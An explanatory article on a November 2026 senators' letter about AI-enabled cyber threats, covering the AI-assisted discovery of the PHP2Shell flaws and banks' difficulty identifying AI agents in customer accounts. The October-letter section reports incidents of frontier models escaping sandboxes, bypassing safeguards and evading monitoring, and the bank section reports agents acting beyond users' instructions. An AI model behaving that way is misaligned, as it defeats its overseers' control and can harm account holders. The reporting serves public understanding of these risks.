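# The Cantwell–Rounds letter on AI-enabled cyber threats, November 2026

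## The letter and the terms it uses

On 17 November 2026, US Senators Maria Cantwell (Democrat, Washington) and Mike Rounds (Republican, South Dakota) wrote to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, about AI-enabled cyber threats. They urged a White House task force that Clayton chairs to launch a national effort against those threats. They wrote that AI is quickly making it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in software, and that American defences are not keeping pace. The Senate Commerce Committee (2026) posted the full text, which is a more reliable source for what the senators asked for than the several news accounts that paraphrase it loosely.

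Both senators hold posts relevant to the subject. Cantwell is the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The committee handles bills on technical standards, which gives it a say over the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that writes such standards. Most of these standards are voluntary for companies. One bill of this kind is the U.S. Senate's *S. 3952* (2026), on AI standards, which Senator Todd Young introduced in February 2026 with Cantwell as a co-sponsor.

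Rounds works on the military side, as chair of the Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity, and co-chairs the Senate Artificial Intelligence Caucus. In March 2025 his subcommittee held a hearing on how the armed forces could use AI in cyber operations, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025). That July he introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2606* (2025), a bill to make the head of Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, finish a roadmap for working with industry on AI-enabled cyber capabilities. The letter reflects both senators' careers, with NIST getting most of the drafting work and defence contractors among the first in line for protection. Neither senator's post includes the power to give orders to the executive branch, so the letter is a request.

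The letter was sent to Clayton, who heads the US intelligence community. Johnson (2026) describes him as the new White House "AI czar" in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. The administration announced his task force as the "Super Intelligence Force", but the senators call it the "Super Intelligence Task Force". Clayton had not commented on the letter when Greig and Smalley (2026) reported on it the next day in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*.

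### Why the task force has "Super Intelligence" in its name

President Trump had changed the government's vocabulary seven weeks before the letter, so the name "Super Intelligence Task Force" does not imply that the task force deals with superintelligence in the AI industry's sense. In the industry the term, written as one word, usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

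On 29 September 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). He told executive departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The legal definition also stays the same. Under the order, SI covers whatever federal law already defines as AI: a machine-based system that, for objectives humans have set, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A bank's fraud filter and a program that scans code for flaws both meet this definition.

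The definition may change. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new one, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. The deadline was 28 November, eleven days after the senators wrote, and Congress would still have to pass any change to the statute. On 6 December, Giella gave the old definition and found both "SI" and "AI" on the websites of the State and Energy Departments. Cantwell and Rounds, who are not part of the executive branch, write "AI" throughout and use "Super Intelligence" only in the task force's name.

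### Vulnerability, exploit, patch and agent

A dental clinic's online booking page can illustrate the security terms. Suppose a patient follows a link ending in an appointment number, such as 4127, and sees the appointment. If the software doesn't check that the person asking is the person who booked, anyone who changes 4127 to 4128 can see a stranger's name, phone number and treatment. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone do what the software should forbid. An *exploit* is a working method of using that flaw, such as a ten-line script that counts upwards from 1 and saves every record it finds.

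The *patch* is the software maker's corrected version, with the check added. It protects a system only after it is installed. If the maker publishes it on a Monday and the clinic installs it three weeks later, the script keeps working against the clinic for those three weeks. They are part of the clinic's *exposure window*, the time during which attackers can use a known vulnerability against a system that is not yet protected. The clinic can close the window sooner with a *temporary protection*, such as a filter in front of the server that rejects any request for an appointment other than the visitor's own. The filter stops the script from working but leaves the flaw in the software.

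An *AI agent* is an AI model that uses tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human direction at each step. The clinic's contractor might tell one to find and fix security flaws in the booking page. The agent reads the code, changes the number on a test copy of the page, gets a stranger's record back, writes the missing check and runs the page again to confirm that bookings still work. A thief's agent could find the same flaw and then write the script instead of the patch. The contractor's agent could also do harm if it had a password to the live system, because it might read real patients' records while making the repair or write a fix that creates a second flaw.

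The senators use the term "patching" loosely. They list "patching to block attacks" next to "installing permanent fixes" as ways to protect exposed systems immediately. If the permanent fixes are the patches, then "patching" must mean something else, most likely what the clinic's filter does. Security engineers call such filters virtual patches, which probably explains the phrase.

### The senators' argument

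Set out as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning in the letter runs like this:

1. Four recent developments show a growing threat: AI uncovered old flaws in PHP, software that millions of websites use; banks met AI agents in customer accounts and could not tell whose they were; attackers stole data from companies in Japan; and a Chinese-developed model, Qwen, tried to connect to a server in China during a security test.
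2. AI can find flaws, and help attackers exploit them, faster than many organisations can respond. Even when a patch exists, testing and installing it across connected systems can take weeks or months.
3. Individual companies cannot solve a problem that runs through the whole digital economy.
4. The United States has the expertise to lead. It lacks a coordinated national strategy.
5. The task force should therefore bring government and industry together around two priorities, launch a "grand challenge", and draw up a plan.

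The letter's argument depends mostly on its second premise, which the four developments do little to support. The premise compares the speed of attack with the speed of repair, and none of the four comes with a measurement of either. Even if all four are exactly as the senators describe, it remains unclear whether defenders, who also use AI, are falling behind. The senators give no source for the "weeks or months" figure. They name only two outside sources for their evidence: CNN, for the share of websites that the PHP flaw could affect, and Cohere, the AI company whose researchers tested Qwen. They also state the premise in two strengths. Near the top, they say that "our defenses" in general are not keeping pace; further down, they say that "many organizations" cannot respond in time, which is a narrower claim and easier to defend.

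Premise 4 is one explanation for the gap, but others fit the same facts. The clinic that takes three weeks to install a patch may have no technician, or may fear that the update will break its booking page on a working day. A national strategy solves neither problem unless it comes with money, staff or better-tested patches. The senators want the plan to specify the resources and authorities it needs, which leaves room for such help, but they treat the gap mainly as a coordination problem.

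The senators also give no reason why this task force should do the coordinating. In May 2026, a bipartisan group of House members had sent a similar request to the National Cyber Director, who runs a separate White House office. In a letter posted by Rep. Latta's office, they asked for a plan to deal with the vulnerabilities that AI was finding. They argued that agencies must be able to recognise important new AI capabilities and respond quickly, however fast one expects those capabilities to arrive.

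### What they ask for

Cantwell and Rounds ask for the task force to convene leading AI developers (including open-source developers), cybersecurity companies, operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems, NIST, the National Laboratories, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian agencies and critical infrastructure.

That group's first priority is to secure the software and networks already in use, partly with defensive AI tools that look for vulnerabilities continuously, write and test patches, and block attacks before they spread. NIST would write guidance, evaluation methods and standards for the tools. CISA would help speed up their adoption so that they reach hospitals, utilities and small businesses as well as the largest technology companies. Federal websites, software that much of the internet depends on,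 and the supply chains behind national security would come first. The senators want the work to build on existing open standards and industry efforts, and they name the Linux Foundation's Open Secure AI Alliance.

The second priority is to secure the AI agents that do this defensive work. NIST would again lead, with standards for safe testing environments, limits on what an agent may access and do, and continuous monitoring. The standards would also cover the models and software used to build the agents, including foreign models. As far as possible, they should make an agent's behaviour explainable, testable by outsiders and open to audit. The senators insist that the two priorities advance together, because powerful defensive tools achieve little if organisations cannot use them quickly and safely.

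The standards would cover only "defensive AI agents", and the heading refers to "the AI agents we use to discover vulnerabilities in systems". Neither a customer's agent checking a bank balance nor a thief's agent is defensive. Banks' difficulty in telling such agents apart is one of the four developments, but the senators do not request a standard for how agents identify themselves to banks. The closest remedy is their general call for tools that detect and block attacks.

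To put the priorities into practice, they propose a national cyber defence grand challenge, a joint campaign with one demanding goal that outsiders can measure. They cite Operation Patchlight, a proposal from the think tank Institute for Progress, as a model. Government, industry, researchers and the National Laboratories would use AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in widely used software. They would have to show that AI can cut the time "from discovery of a critical vulnerability to effective protection" on real federal systems, critical infrastructure and defence supply chains. That time is close to the exposure window. Because it runs until systems are protected, a project that found many flaws but left them open would fail.

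Last, the senators ask Clayton's task force to develop a plan that identifies the grand challenge, assigns responsibilities to agencies, sets measurable milestones, and specifies the resources and legal authorities the work needs. They do not set a deadline, name a sum of money, or ask the task force to publish the plan.

### The October letter

Five weeks earlier, the same two senators had written to Clayton and to Kratsios, who advises the president and directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Senate records list Kratsios as the witness at a hearing of Cantwell's committee in September 2025.

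The letter of 13 October, by contrast, arose from concern about what the most advanced models might do while their own developers were testing and using them. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, the senators point to "tens of thousands of incidents" that companies and researchers were examining, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their sandboxes (closed testing environments), bypassed safeguards, evaded monitoring or taken other unexpected actions.

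To address that worry, the senators wanted NIST and its testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to work faster on safety and security standards and to have the budget and expertise to do so. They also wanted CAISSI, the Energy Department and the National Laboratories to test advanced models independently, alongside universities and qualified private evaluators. Johnson reports that AI companies and auditors they chose themselves did almost all such testing at the time. Cantwell had already argued at a July 2026 hearing that the federal government must lead the testing of the most capable models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). Defensive AI was the third item on the October list.

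In November that third item becomes the main subject. The senators turn from AI laboratories to the ordinary software that everyone else runs, and from testing AI to getting protection installed. The main additions are the grand challenge, its yardstick, and a plan to make particular agencies answerable for particular tasks. The senators no longer mention CAISSI or ask for models to be tested for biological or chemical dangers. The standards for defensive agents keep part of the October agenda, covering testing environments, permissions and monitoring on a smaller scale.

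### Where press accounts depart from the text

The most consequential mistake is in the summary line of *US cyber defenses 'not keeping pace' with AI-enabled threats, senators warn* (Cirrone, 2026), which says the senators pressed Clayton to "regulate autonomous agents". The senators ask NIST for standards and propose no binding rule for agents. Companies are generally free to ignore a NIST standard unless a law or contract requires them to follow it. The closest the senators come to compulsion is asking that the plan specify the "authorities" it needs, which could mean new legal powers. Johnson made a similar mistake in October when he wrote of "regulations", although the passages he quotes from the senators refer to standards and risk management frameworks.

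The senators describe a single attempted connection by a Qwen model in one company's test, and add that the finding "does not establish deliberate malicious behavior". They do not say that people are using Chinese-developed models widely for "a variety of nefarious purposes", a claim Greig and Smalley attribute to them. Greig and Smalley separately report an FBI warning about a Chinese tool that automates parts of an intrusion, but that warning is not in the letter. They also put CISA "in charge of" spreading defensive tools, whereas the senators asked it to "help".

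Other differences are smaller. Cirrone's summary says the senators cited "banking disruptions", which suggests the outages that hit banks and other companies that month. The senators don't mention outages; their concern about banks is the unidentified agents. *Senators urge White House action as AI cyber threats escalate* (Miller, 2026) says the threats are "catching up to" American defences, which implies the defences are still ahead. The senators think the defences are already falling behind. Political Wire's *Senators Urge ‘Immediate’ Action On AI Cyber Threats* (2026) repeats the quotation "take immediate action" from Politico. Those words are not in the letter, though the senators may have used them elsewhere.

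## The PHP flaws found with AI

The senators first cite the discovery of two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers. Security researchers nicknamed the pair PHP2Shell. On 21 October 2026, four weeks before Cantwell and Rounds wrote to Clayton, PHP's maintainers released patches and organisations around the world took websites offline as a precaution.

### What PHP does when someone opens a web page

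When a patient opens the dental clinic's booking page, the browser sends a request to the clinic's server, which passes it to PHP. PHP runs the clinic's program, which looks up the free appointments in a database, builds a page that lists them and returns it to the browser. The same PHP process then does this again for the next visitor.

Many site owners never write such a program. They install a ready-made one such as WordPress, Drupal or Joomla, all of which run on PHP, as does the software behind Wikipedia. The missing check on the booking page was a flaw in one clinic's program, so it exposed only that clinic. The PHP2Shell flaws were in the engine that runs all of these programs, so even a site with carefully written code could be open to attack until its server had a new copy of PHP. *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026) reports that the security firm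 Wordfence confirmed that updating WordPress did not help.

Both flaws come from PHP failing to discard everything about one visitor's request before starting the next. If a request ended in a fatal error, such as running out of memory, PHP could leave damaged data behind, and a later request could use that data as if it were sound. Engineers call such mistakes memory-safety flaws.

*PHP2Shell*, a post from the security company Wiz (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), reports that an attacker could run programs on the server without logging in, and so steal data or change what the sites display. An attacker could also read whatever the PHP process held in memory, which might include other visitors' passwords and the server's own keys. The Wiz researchers took control of WordPress, Drupal and Joomla installations to show that the attack worked. Each flaw scored 9.2 out of 10 on the usual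 severity scale.

### Who found the flaws

People had known about the underlying weakness for years without seeing how dangerous it was. *php2shell*, a history by Calif, the security research firm that found the first working attack, begins in 2004. That year Stefan Esser, then the best-known PHP security researcher, discovered that attackers could remotely exploit the way PHP handled its memory limit. He thought the problem serious enough to keep his exploit private. In 2020 a user reported that PHP failed to clean up some temporary files after running out of memory, but the report looked harmless and attracted little attention.

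In 2024 the security company Quarkslab found the same problem during an audit of PHP. Nobody had proved that an attacker could use it, so it stayed unfixed. The audit lasted two months, and budget constraints limited it to the most critical parts of the code, according to *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) from the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that supports the language's development.

In June 2026 OpenAI announced a programme to help the maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes AI-assisted research whose findings security engineers check first. OpenAI invited Calif to take part. Calif chose PHP because so much depends on it, and Esser put the firm in touch with the PHP Foundation.

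Calif says it started the work on 30 July and made the discovery on 1 August. Its researchers had not expected to find anything critical, because "everyone and every lab had already done extensive AI assisted audits" of PHP. They made the discovery by asking questions that followed from Esser's old findings. Their first version of the attack worked against WordPress. They then found two better variants, which let them reliably attack two common ways of running PHP.

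The model was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, an October post that shares its title with the June announcement, credits Calif with using it to identify "a critical flaw". The post adds that Wiz discovered and reported both flaws independently. Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026) instead describes Wiz as one of the organisations that verified Calif's discovery. The difference matters for judging the threat because if two teams with AI tools separately found the same flaws, which nobody had found in two decades, a malicious third team could plausibly have found them too.

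Tzadik and colleagues are more specific than OpenAI about the work AI did. To turn the weakness into an attack, they had to chain several flaws together, adapt the result to each target's memory layout, and repeatedly test and debug it. With the most advanced models, they could produce working exploits for several applications in hours. They say that doing the same work without AI would be at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve.

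### From discovery to the emergency patches

PHP's maintainers wrote the patches and released them 81 days after Calif's discovery. For about two months of that time, OpenAI led a group of maintainers, researchers and security companies that worked in private. Cloudflare, Fastly, Google, Microsoft and others prepared temporary protections for their customers.

EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that, according to the PHP Foundation, a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus slowed work on one of the flaws for months. The final step depended on a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, who prepared installable packages of the new versions, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

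The group wanted to publish the flaws and the patches together. Krazit attributes the secrecy to current AI models' ability to produce an exploit very quickly once a flaw is known. On 20 October the PHP team announced that it would release two critical fixes at 14:00 UTC the next day, without revealing what they were for. It reserved the right to release them early if details became public or attacks began (Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*). After the flaws' catalogue numbers started circulating online, the team brought the release forward to 13:40.

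The first known attempt to exploit PHP2Shell came four days before the patch. Amazon found the attempt, dated 17 October, in MadPot, its system of decoy servers, according to a statement quoted by Tsai (2026) in *PHP2Shell*. The date doesn't settle whether the person responsible had heard about the flaws from someone in the group or had found them alone. OpenAI said that AI had found the problem before attackers did, as Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell*. By these dates, AI found it eleven weeks before the first known attempt.

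Krazit writes that many sites went offline in anticipation of the release. The Netherlands' national cyber security centre took down its own site, as did government agencies and media organisations elsewhere. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, points out that this downtime is not evidence that anyone had hacked those sites.

Switching off was crude but reasonable on a morning when attackers might already have the exploit. According to Barnes (2026), in *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, the PHP team said that no complete mitigation existed. When someone suggested that changing a setting might be enough, the PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard answered that "the only mitigation is patching / upgrading PHP". The filters from Cloudflare and the others could lower the risk for a few hours or days, but nobody on the PHP side would call them a substitute for patching.

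Some site owners had to upgrade PHP before they could install the patch. The four new releases covered PHP 8.2 to 8.5, but at least one of the flaws affects versions as far back as 5.4. Moving a site from PHP 8.1 or older to a newer version can break the program running on it. Digital Matters' *PHP2Shell* (2026) calls these sites the hardest to fix.

### Whether AI "uncovered" them

Cantwell and Rounds write that AI "uncovered" the flaws. The full title of the Wiz post also credits AI with uncovering them, and the full title of OpenAI's October post credits "agents." In the text of the posts, however, both companies credit people with the discoveries. Wiz's researchers write that AI "helped us find and fix" the flaws, and OpenAI writes that Calif found one "using" its model.

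The text is closer to what happened. Calif's researchers chose the target, and they knew where to look from a twenty-year-old line of research. Calif says earlier AI-assisted audits of the same code had found nothing of the kind. The earlier auditors may have used weaker models, so this doesn't prove that the questions made the difference, but it makes it hard to argue that the model would have found the flaws no matter who used it.

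"Uncovered" is also slightly inaccurate, since a user reported the weakness in 2020 and an audit found it again in 2024. Before August 2026, though, nobody had proved that an attacker could do serious damage with it, and AI's contribution to that proof looks large. Wiz and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in saying so, but the sequence of events supports them. The 2024 auditors found the weakness and did not produce an attack, and two years later AI-assisted researchers produced one within days.

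In the context of the senators' argument, this second kind of help is more worrying. Software projects keep long lists of bugs that look harmless because exploiting them seems too difficult. Tzadik and colleagues argue that this difficulty may no longer protect anyone, since AI makes the bugs much easier to exploit. If they are right, some of the bugs on those lists, which attackers can also read, are already vulnerabilities.

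### How old the flaws were

Published ages for the flaws range from two years to "decades", depending on where one starts counting. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* mentions a "two-year-old bug" in its headline. Tzadik and colleagues write both that the flaws had been in PHP for decades and that they had stayed hidden for more than a decade.

| Starting point | Year | Age in October 2026 |
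| --- | --- | --- |
| Esser's memory-limit flaw, a forerunner | 2004 | 22 years |
| PHP 5.4, the oldest version Wiz lists as affected | 2012 | 14 years |
| Report of the "harmless" bug | 2020 | 6 years |
| Audit that met the bug again | 2024 | 2 years |
| Calif's first working attack | 2026 | under 3 months |

The best-supported age for the flaws themselves is about fourteen years, because that figure is based on which versions are vulnerable. "Decades" is accurate only if one includes Esser's forerunner. The headline's two years are probably counted from the audit. By any of the first four counts, the senators are right to treat the flaws as old.

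### What the 70% counts

The senators also say that the flaws could affect up to 70% of websites. That figure is an estimate of the share of websites that use PHP, not a count of sites tested for the flaws. Krazit traces it to W3Techs, a company that surveys the technology behind websites and counts only sites whose programming language it can identify.

The wording around the 70% figure grew stronger as it was repeated. Wiz states in its post that PHP powers 70% of websites, but the post's title describes the flaws as "affecting 70% of the Internet". *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) ran under a headline about a flaw that "could take down 70% of the internet". The senators wrote "up to", which is more careful than either of these.

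At least at first, the number of sites using PHP was unusually close to the number that were vulnerable. Nearly every version of PHP had at least one of the flaws, and Barnes reports that they affected every installation that serves web requests. So on the morning of 21 October, 70% was a defensible upper limit on the share of sites that were vulnerable. The share an attacker could have broken into was smaller, for several reasons.

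Some large hosts had protected their customers in advance. WordPress.com told its users on the day of the patches that their sites were already safe (Stewart, 2026, *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*). Those sites all use PHP and are counted in the 70%. The attack also depended on circumstances. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says the flaws let an attacker run code "under the right conditions". Tzadik and colleagues, who stress the danger, call exploitation fairly easy "in some cases". The PHP team rated the risk highest for one way of connecting PHP to a web server, for which it had an exploit that worked before any of the site's own code ran.

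The patches had been out for 27 days when the senators wrote on 17 November. Sites whose owner or host had installed them were no longer vulnerable but were still counted in the 70%. The figure also gives an abandoned hobby blog the same weight as a hospital's patient portal, so even an exact percentage would do little to help Clayton judge the risk to critical infrastructure.

A flaw in Java, another programming language, raised the same difficulty in the week of the letter. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) repeats a New York Times description of Java as a language that government agencies and about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use, which is again a count of users. The article is about the many bugs that AI systems are finding, but its mention of the Java flaw is much weaker evidence of AI's role than the finders' own accounts of PHP2Shell, so the PHP case is the better basis for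 conclusions.

### After the patches

Attackers used PHP2Shell, but apparently not on a large scale, as SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. That is a milder result than Wiz's post suggested. Tzadik and colleagues ranked the findings among the most severe in PHP, "and arguably in software history", and compared them with Heartbleed and Log4Shell, two flaws that set off worldwide emergencies in 2014 and 2021.

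There are at least three possible reasons for the low count of visible attacks. The early preparation may have worked. The attack may have been too intricate to repeat across thousands of different servers. Or attackers may have avoided notice, since someone who copies a server's keys out of memory gains nothing by defacing the home page. Only the first would be good news for defenders in general, and the count does not show which reasons apply.

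It is hard to establish how quickly owners installed the patches. A developer writing as sonic0002 (2026) warned in *PHP2Shell* that the version number a server reports can mislead in both directions. A fully patched server running Ubuntu 24.04, a widely used operating system, still reports PHP 8.3.6, although the PHP project's first fixed release in that series is 8.3.36, because Ubuntu's maintainers add security fixes to the old version without changing its number. An internet scan for version numbers would therefore wrongly list that server as vulnerable. A server can also appear patched when it isn't, because the new PHP is on its disk but a process that nobody has restarted is still running the old one.

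The grand challenge's measure is difficult to apply here because the time to protection is hard to observe from outside and varies between systems. For example, WordPress.com sites were protected within 81 days of Calif's discovery, but an unmaintained site on PHP 8.1 may still have no protection.

Two days after the October patches, someone disclosed another PHP flaw that let attackers run code on a server. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026), apparently about the same flaw, reported on 26 October that there would be no emergency patch. The fix was still on its way on 19 November, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026). phpAfterShell followed four days later and reopened PHP2Shell's route of attack, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026). Wiz's earlier claim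 that the October patch dealt with the problem at its core and eliminated all variants now looks too confident.

The flaw of 23 October would have supported the senators' argument better than PHP2Shell did. On the day they wrote, the flaw had been public for 25 days and site owners still had no patch to install.

### Whom AI helped

In the PHP case, the documented uses of AI helped defenders. Researchers using AI tools found the attack first, and the warning gave hosts and security companies weeks to prepare. AI also helped test the repairs, according to Popular AI. The senators cite PHP2Shell as evidence of a growing threat, but the researchers who made the discovery they describe were trying to get the flaws fixed.

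The evidence that AI could help attackers is indirect but strong. Wiz's researchers took only hours to build the kind of exploits a criminal would want, and a criminal would not need to tell the model that the target was real. Releasing a patch makes the work easier, since anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. Server owners then have to install the patch before attackers use it to build an exploit. The date and target of the attempt that Amazon recorded on 17 October do not show whether AI played any part in it.

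AI shortened the search for flaws to a few days and the building of exploits to hours. It did much less to speed up repairs, because a handful of specialists had to agree on a fix and a volunteer had to package it before site owners could install anything. OpenAI acknowledged this in June, writing that "discovery alone does not protect users" and that many maintainers were already sorting through more reports with the same limited time. The PHP Foundation has since begun to change how it makes security decisions and is looking for lasting funding. A national strategy could help fairly directly by providing that funding.

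## AI agents that banks cannot identify

In their second example, Cantwell and Rounds write that major US banks "have reported they are confronting unauthorized AI agents" in customer accounts, and that banks sometimes cannot tell whether an agent works for the customer or is "a rogue actor". The banks' login pages worked as designed and let in whoever had the right password, whereas PHP2Shell was a software flaw remedied by a patch. Greig and Smalley link the senators' passage to an Axios story of 22 October 2026 that has the same elements.

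### What the banks reported

The Axios story *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who describe outside AI agents operating inside customers' accounts. Mills names Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk. Only "some" banks, which Mills does not identify, knew of actual unauthorised access. The story does not count cases or report any lost money or data. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

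The customer had generally given the agent a username and password. Mills repeated the point in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, saying that in "a lot of cases" customers give their login to an agent the bank has not vetted. Most banks forbid this by requiring customers to log in themselves.

Mills's sources also described agents that contacted call centres and others that appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. The second claim is the most alarming and the hardest to check, since many banks, according to the same sources, cannot tell whether an agent is doing what the customer asked. A bank that suspected an agent had exceeded its instructions would have to ask the customer.

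On the record, Morgan Stanley said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", which does not rule out agents that used customers' passwords on their instructions. JPMorgan told Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, that it does not allow access when it detects an outside agent using a customer's credentials. Rick Wurster, who runs the brokerage Charles Schwab, said on 14 October that it was intercepting unauthorised agents that tried to log in for clients, according to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026). JPMorgan and Schwab were both describing attempts they stop. The claim that agents got in and that banks could not identify them comes from unnamed sources, so the senators' "have reported" makes it sound more official than it was.

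### What "unauthorized" can mean

Suppose a customer has $20,000 in a checking account that pays 0.1% interest, or $20 a year. She asks an AI agent to look for a better rate. At 4% she would earn $800.

Whether the agent may act for the customer depends on three things. *Authentication* establishes who is logging in. *Authorisation* determines what that party may do in the account, such as read the balance, pay the electricity bill or send $15,000 to a new account. *Delegation* is the customer's decision to pass some of her own rights to someone else. People use "unauthorized" when any of these is missing, so the word can describe either a thief or a helper to whom the customer gave access against the bank's rules.

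The quickest way for her to start is to type her bank password into the agent's app. The agent then enters it on the bank's login page. If the bank texts her a one-time code, the agent asks her for that too. The bank's system records the login as hers. The agent can now do anything she can do in her online account, although she only wanted it to compare rates.

She could instead connect the agent through the bank's official interface. The app sends her to the bank, where she logs in herself and chooses what to share. The bank then issues the app a *token*, a string of characters that works like a password but gives limited access. It might let the app read the transactions in one account for 90 days and do nothing else. If she changes her mind, the bank can cancel the token without changing her password.

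A thief might trick her into entering her password on a fake website, then give the password to his own agent. She never authorized that agent, but it logs in just as hers did.

| | Customer shares her password | Customer uses the official interface | Thief's agent uses a stolen password |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is logging in? | The bank's records show the customer | The bank knows the customer and the app | The bank's records show the customer |
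| What can the agent do? | Anything the customer can | Only what the token allows | Anything the customer can |
| Did the customer agree? | Yes, but the bank has no record of it | Yes, and the bank has a record | No |

### Why a thief's agent can pass for the customer's

Whether a customer has shared a password with an AI agent or a thief has stolen it, the bank receives the right credentials from software on an unfamiliar machine. When few honest customers used software to log in, its presence was a good reason to suspect a thief, but that reason gets weaker as more customers use agents. *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), an industry commentary in Digital Transactions, argues that banks can spot older kinds of bot but that their fraud controls still assume a human is behind every session. Speakers at a banking conference made the same point in American Banker's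 *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

The bank may also be unable to tell from the agent's next action whether it is working for the customer or a thief. A thief's agent would probably try to send most of the balance to an account the customer has never used, but so would a customer's agent looking for 4% interest.

In a survey by Darwinium, a fraud prevention company, 52% of banks could not tell good agent traffic from bad, compared with an average of about 40% across industries. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports these figures and notes that such banks must either block agents or let them in and perhaps accept more fraud. Darwinium benefits from this concern, but its result agrees with what bank executives told Mills.

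One of those executives described a struggle to tell whether the user had authorised an agent or it had "gone rogue". The customer's own agent might also do something she did not ask for. Identifying the agent correctly would not prevent that, so the bank would also need to limit what the agent can do.

### Remedies on offer

Large US banks first responded with a blanket restriction. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that within one week in October they adopted the same rule, which lets outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own. A bank can block only the agents it detects, so it will let in any agent it mistakes for its customer.

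Limited access through an official interface is the most common approach. Mills reports that most banks have authorised read-only access or are moving towards it. Citi lets customers grant it to certain data-sharing companies, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). The data-sharing company Plaid connects financial accounts to Muse, the personal assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, so that users can ask about their balances and investments. Schwab plans an interface through which outside AI models could fetch balances and research but not make transfers. Banks without an official interface may know little about their customers' agents, according to *Your customers' AI agents are coming* (Akoya, 2026). Akoya sells such access, but the point holds because customers of those banks can give an agent access only by sharing their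 password.

Bank of America wants a person to approve any money that leaves an account. The bank might send the customer's phone a message naming the amount and the recipient, and hold the transfer until she agrees. It would not need to know whose agent made the request, because a thief's agent and a customer's confused agent would both have to wait for her approval. Confirmation fails if she approves without reading or if the agent also controls her phone, and it would not stop a thief's agent from reading her statements. In August the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on similar terms. Users had to approve trades, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

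Robinhood, a US brokerage, instead limits the possible loss by offering separate accounts for agents, with spending limits and a switch that shuts the agent off, though the customer bears the risk.

Other companies want agents to identify themselves. As of October, Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service AI, were still developing a standard called Poppy for how a personal agent identifies itself to a company and gets the customer's permission. A thief's agent would have no reason to use such a standard and could go on posing as the customer. But if all honest agents identified themselves, software that logged in with a password would again be a sign of fraud.

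That will happen only if the official route lets customers do what they want. As long as tokens cannot move money, customers who want an agent to move theirs have a reason to share their passwords, so the banks' current position may prolong the password sharing they complain about. Some banks are working on this. Evident Insights' *How to unchain your agent* reports that JPMorgan's executives have said the bank is building a safer way for agents to get access, and that its payments arm is working with the French company Mirakl on a system that lets agents pay for purchases.

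### Whether banks have another reason to shut agents out

The customer in the example would gain $780 a year from her agent, much of it at her bank's expense. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September 2026 that AI assistants could move household cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. Albu reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits on which they pay no interest. Paying 3% would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. A year earlier, the consultancy McKinsey had estimated that such agents could cut bank profits worldwide by up to $170 billion by 2027 if banks failed to adapt (OECD, *McKinsey Warns Agentic AI Could Cut Global Bank Profits by $170 Billion*, 2025).

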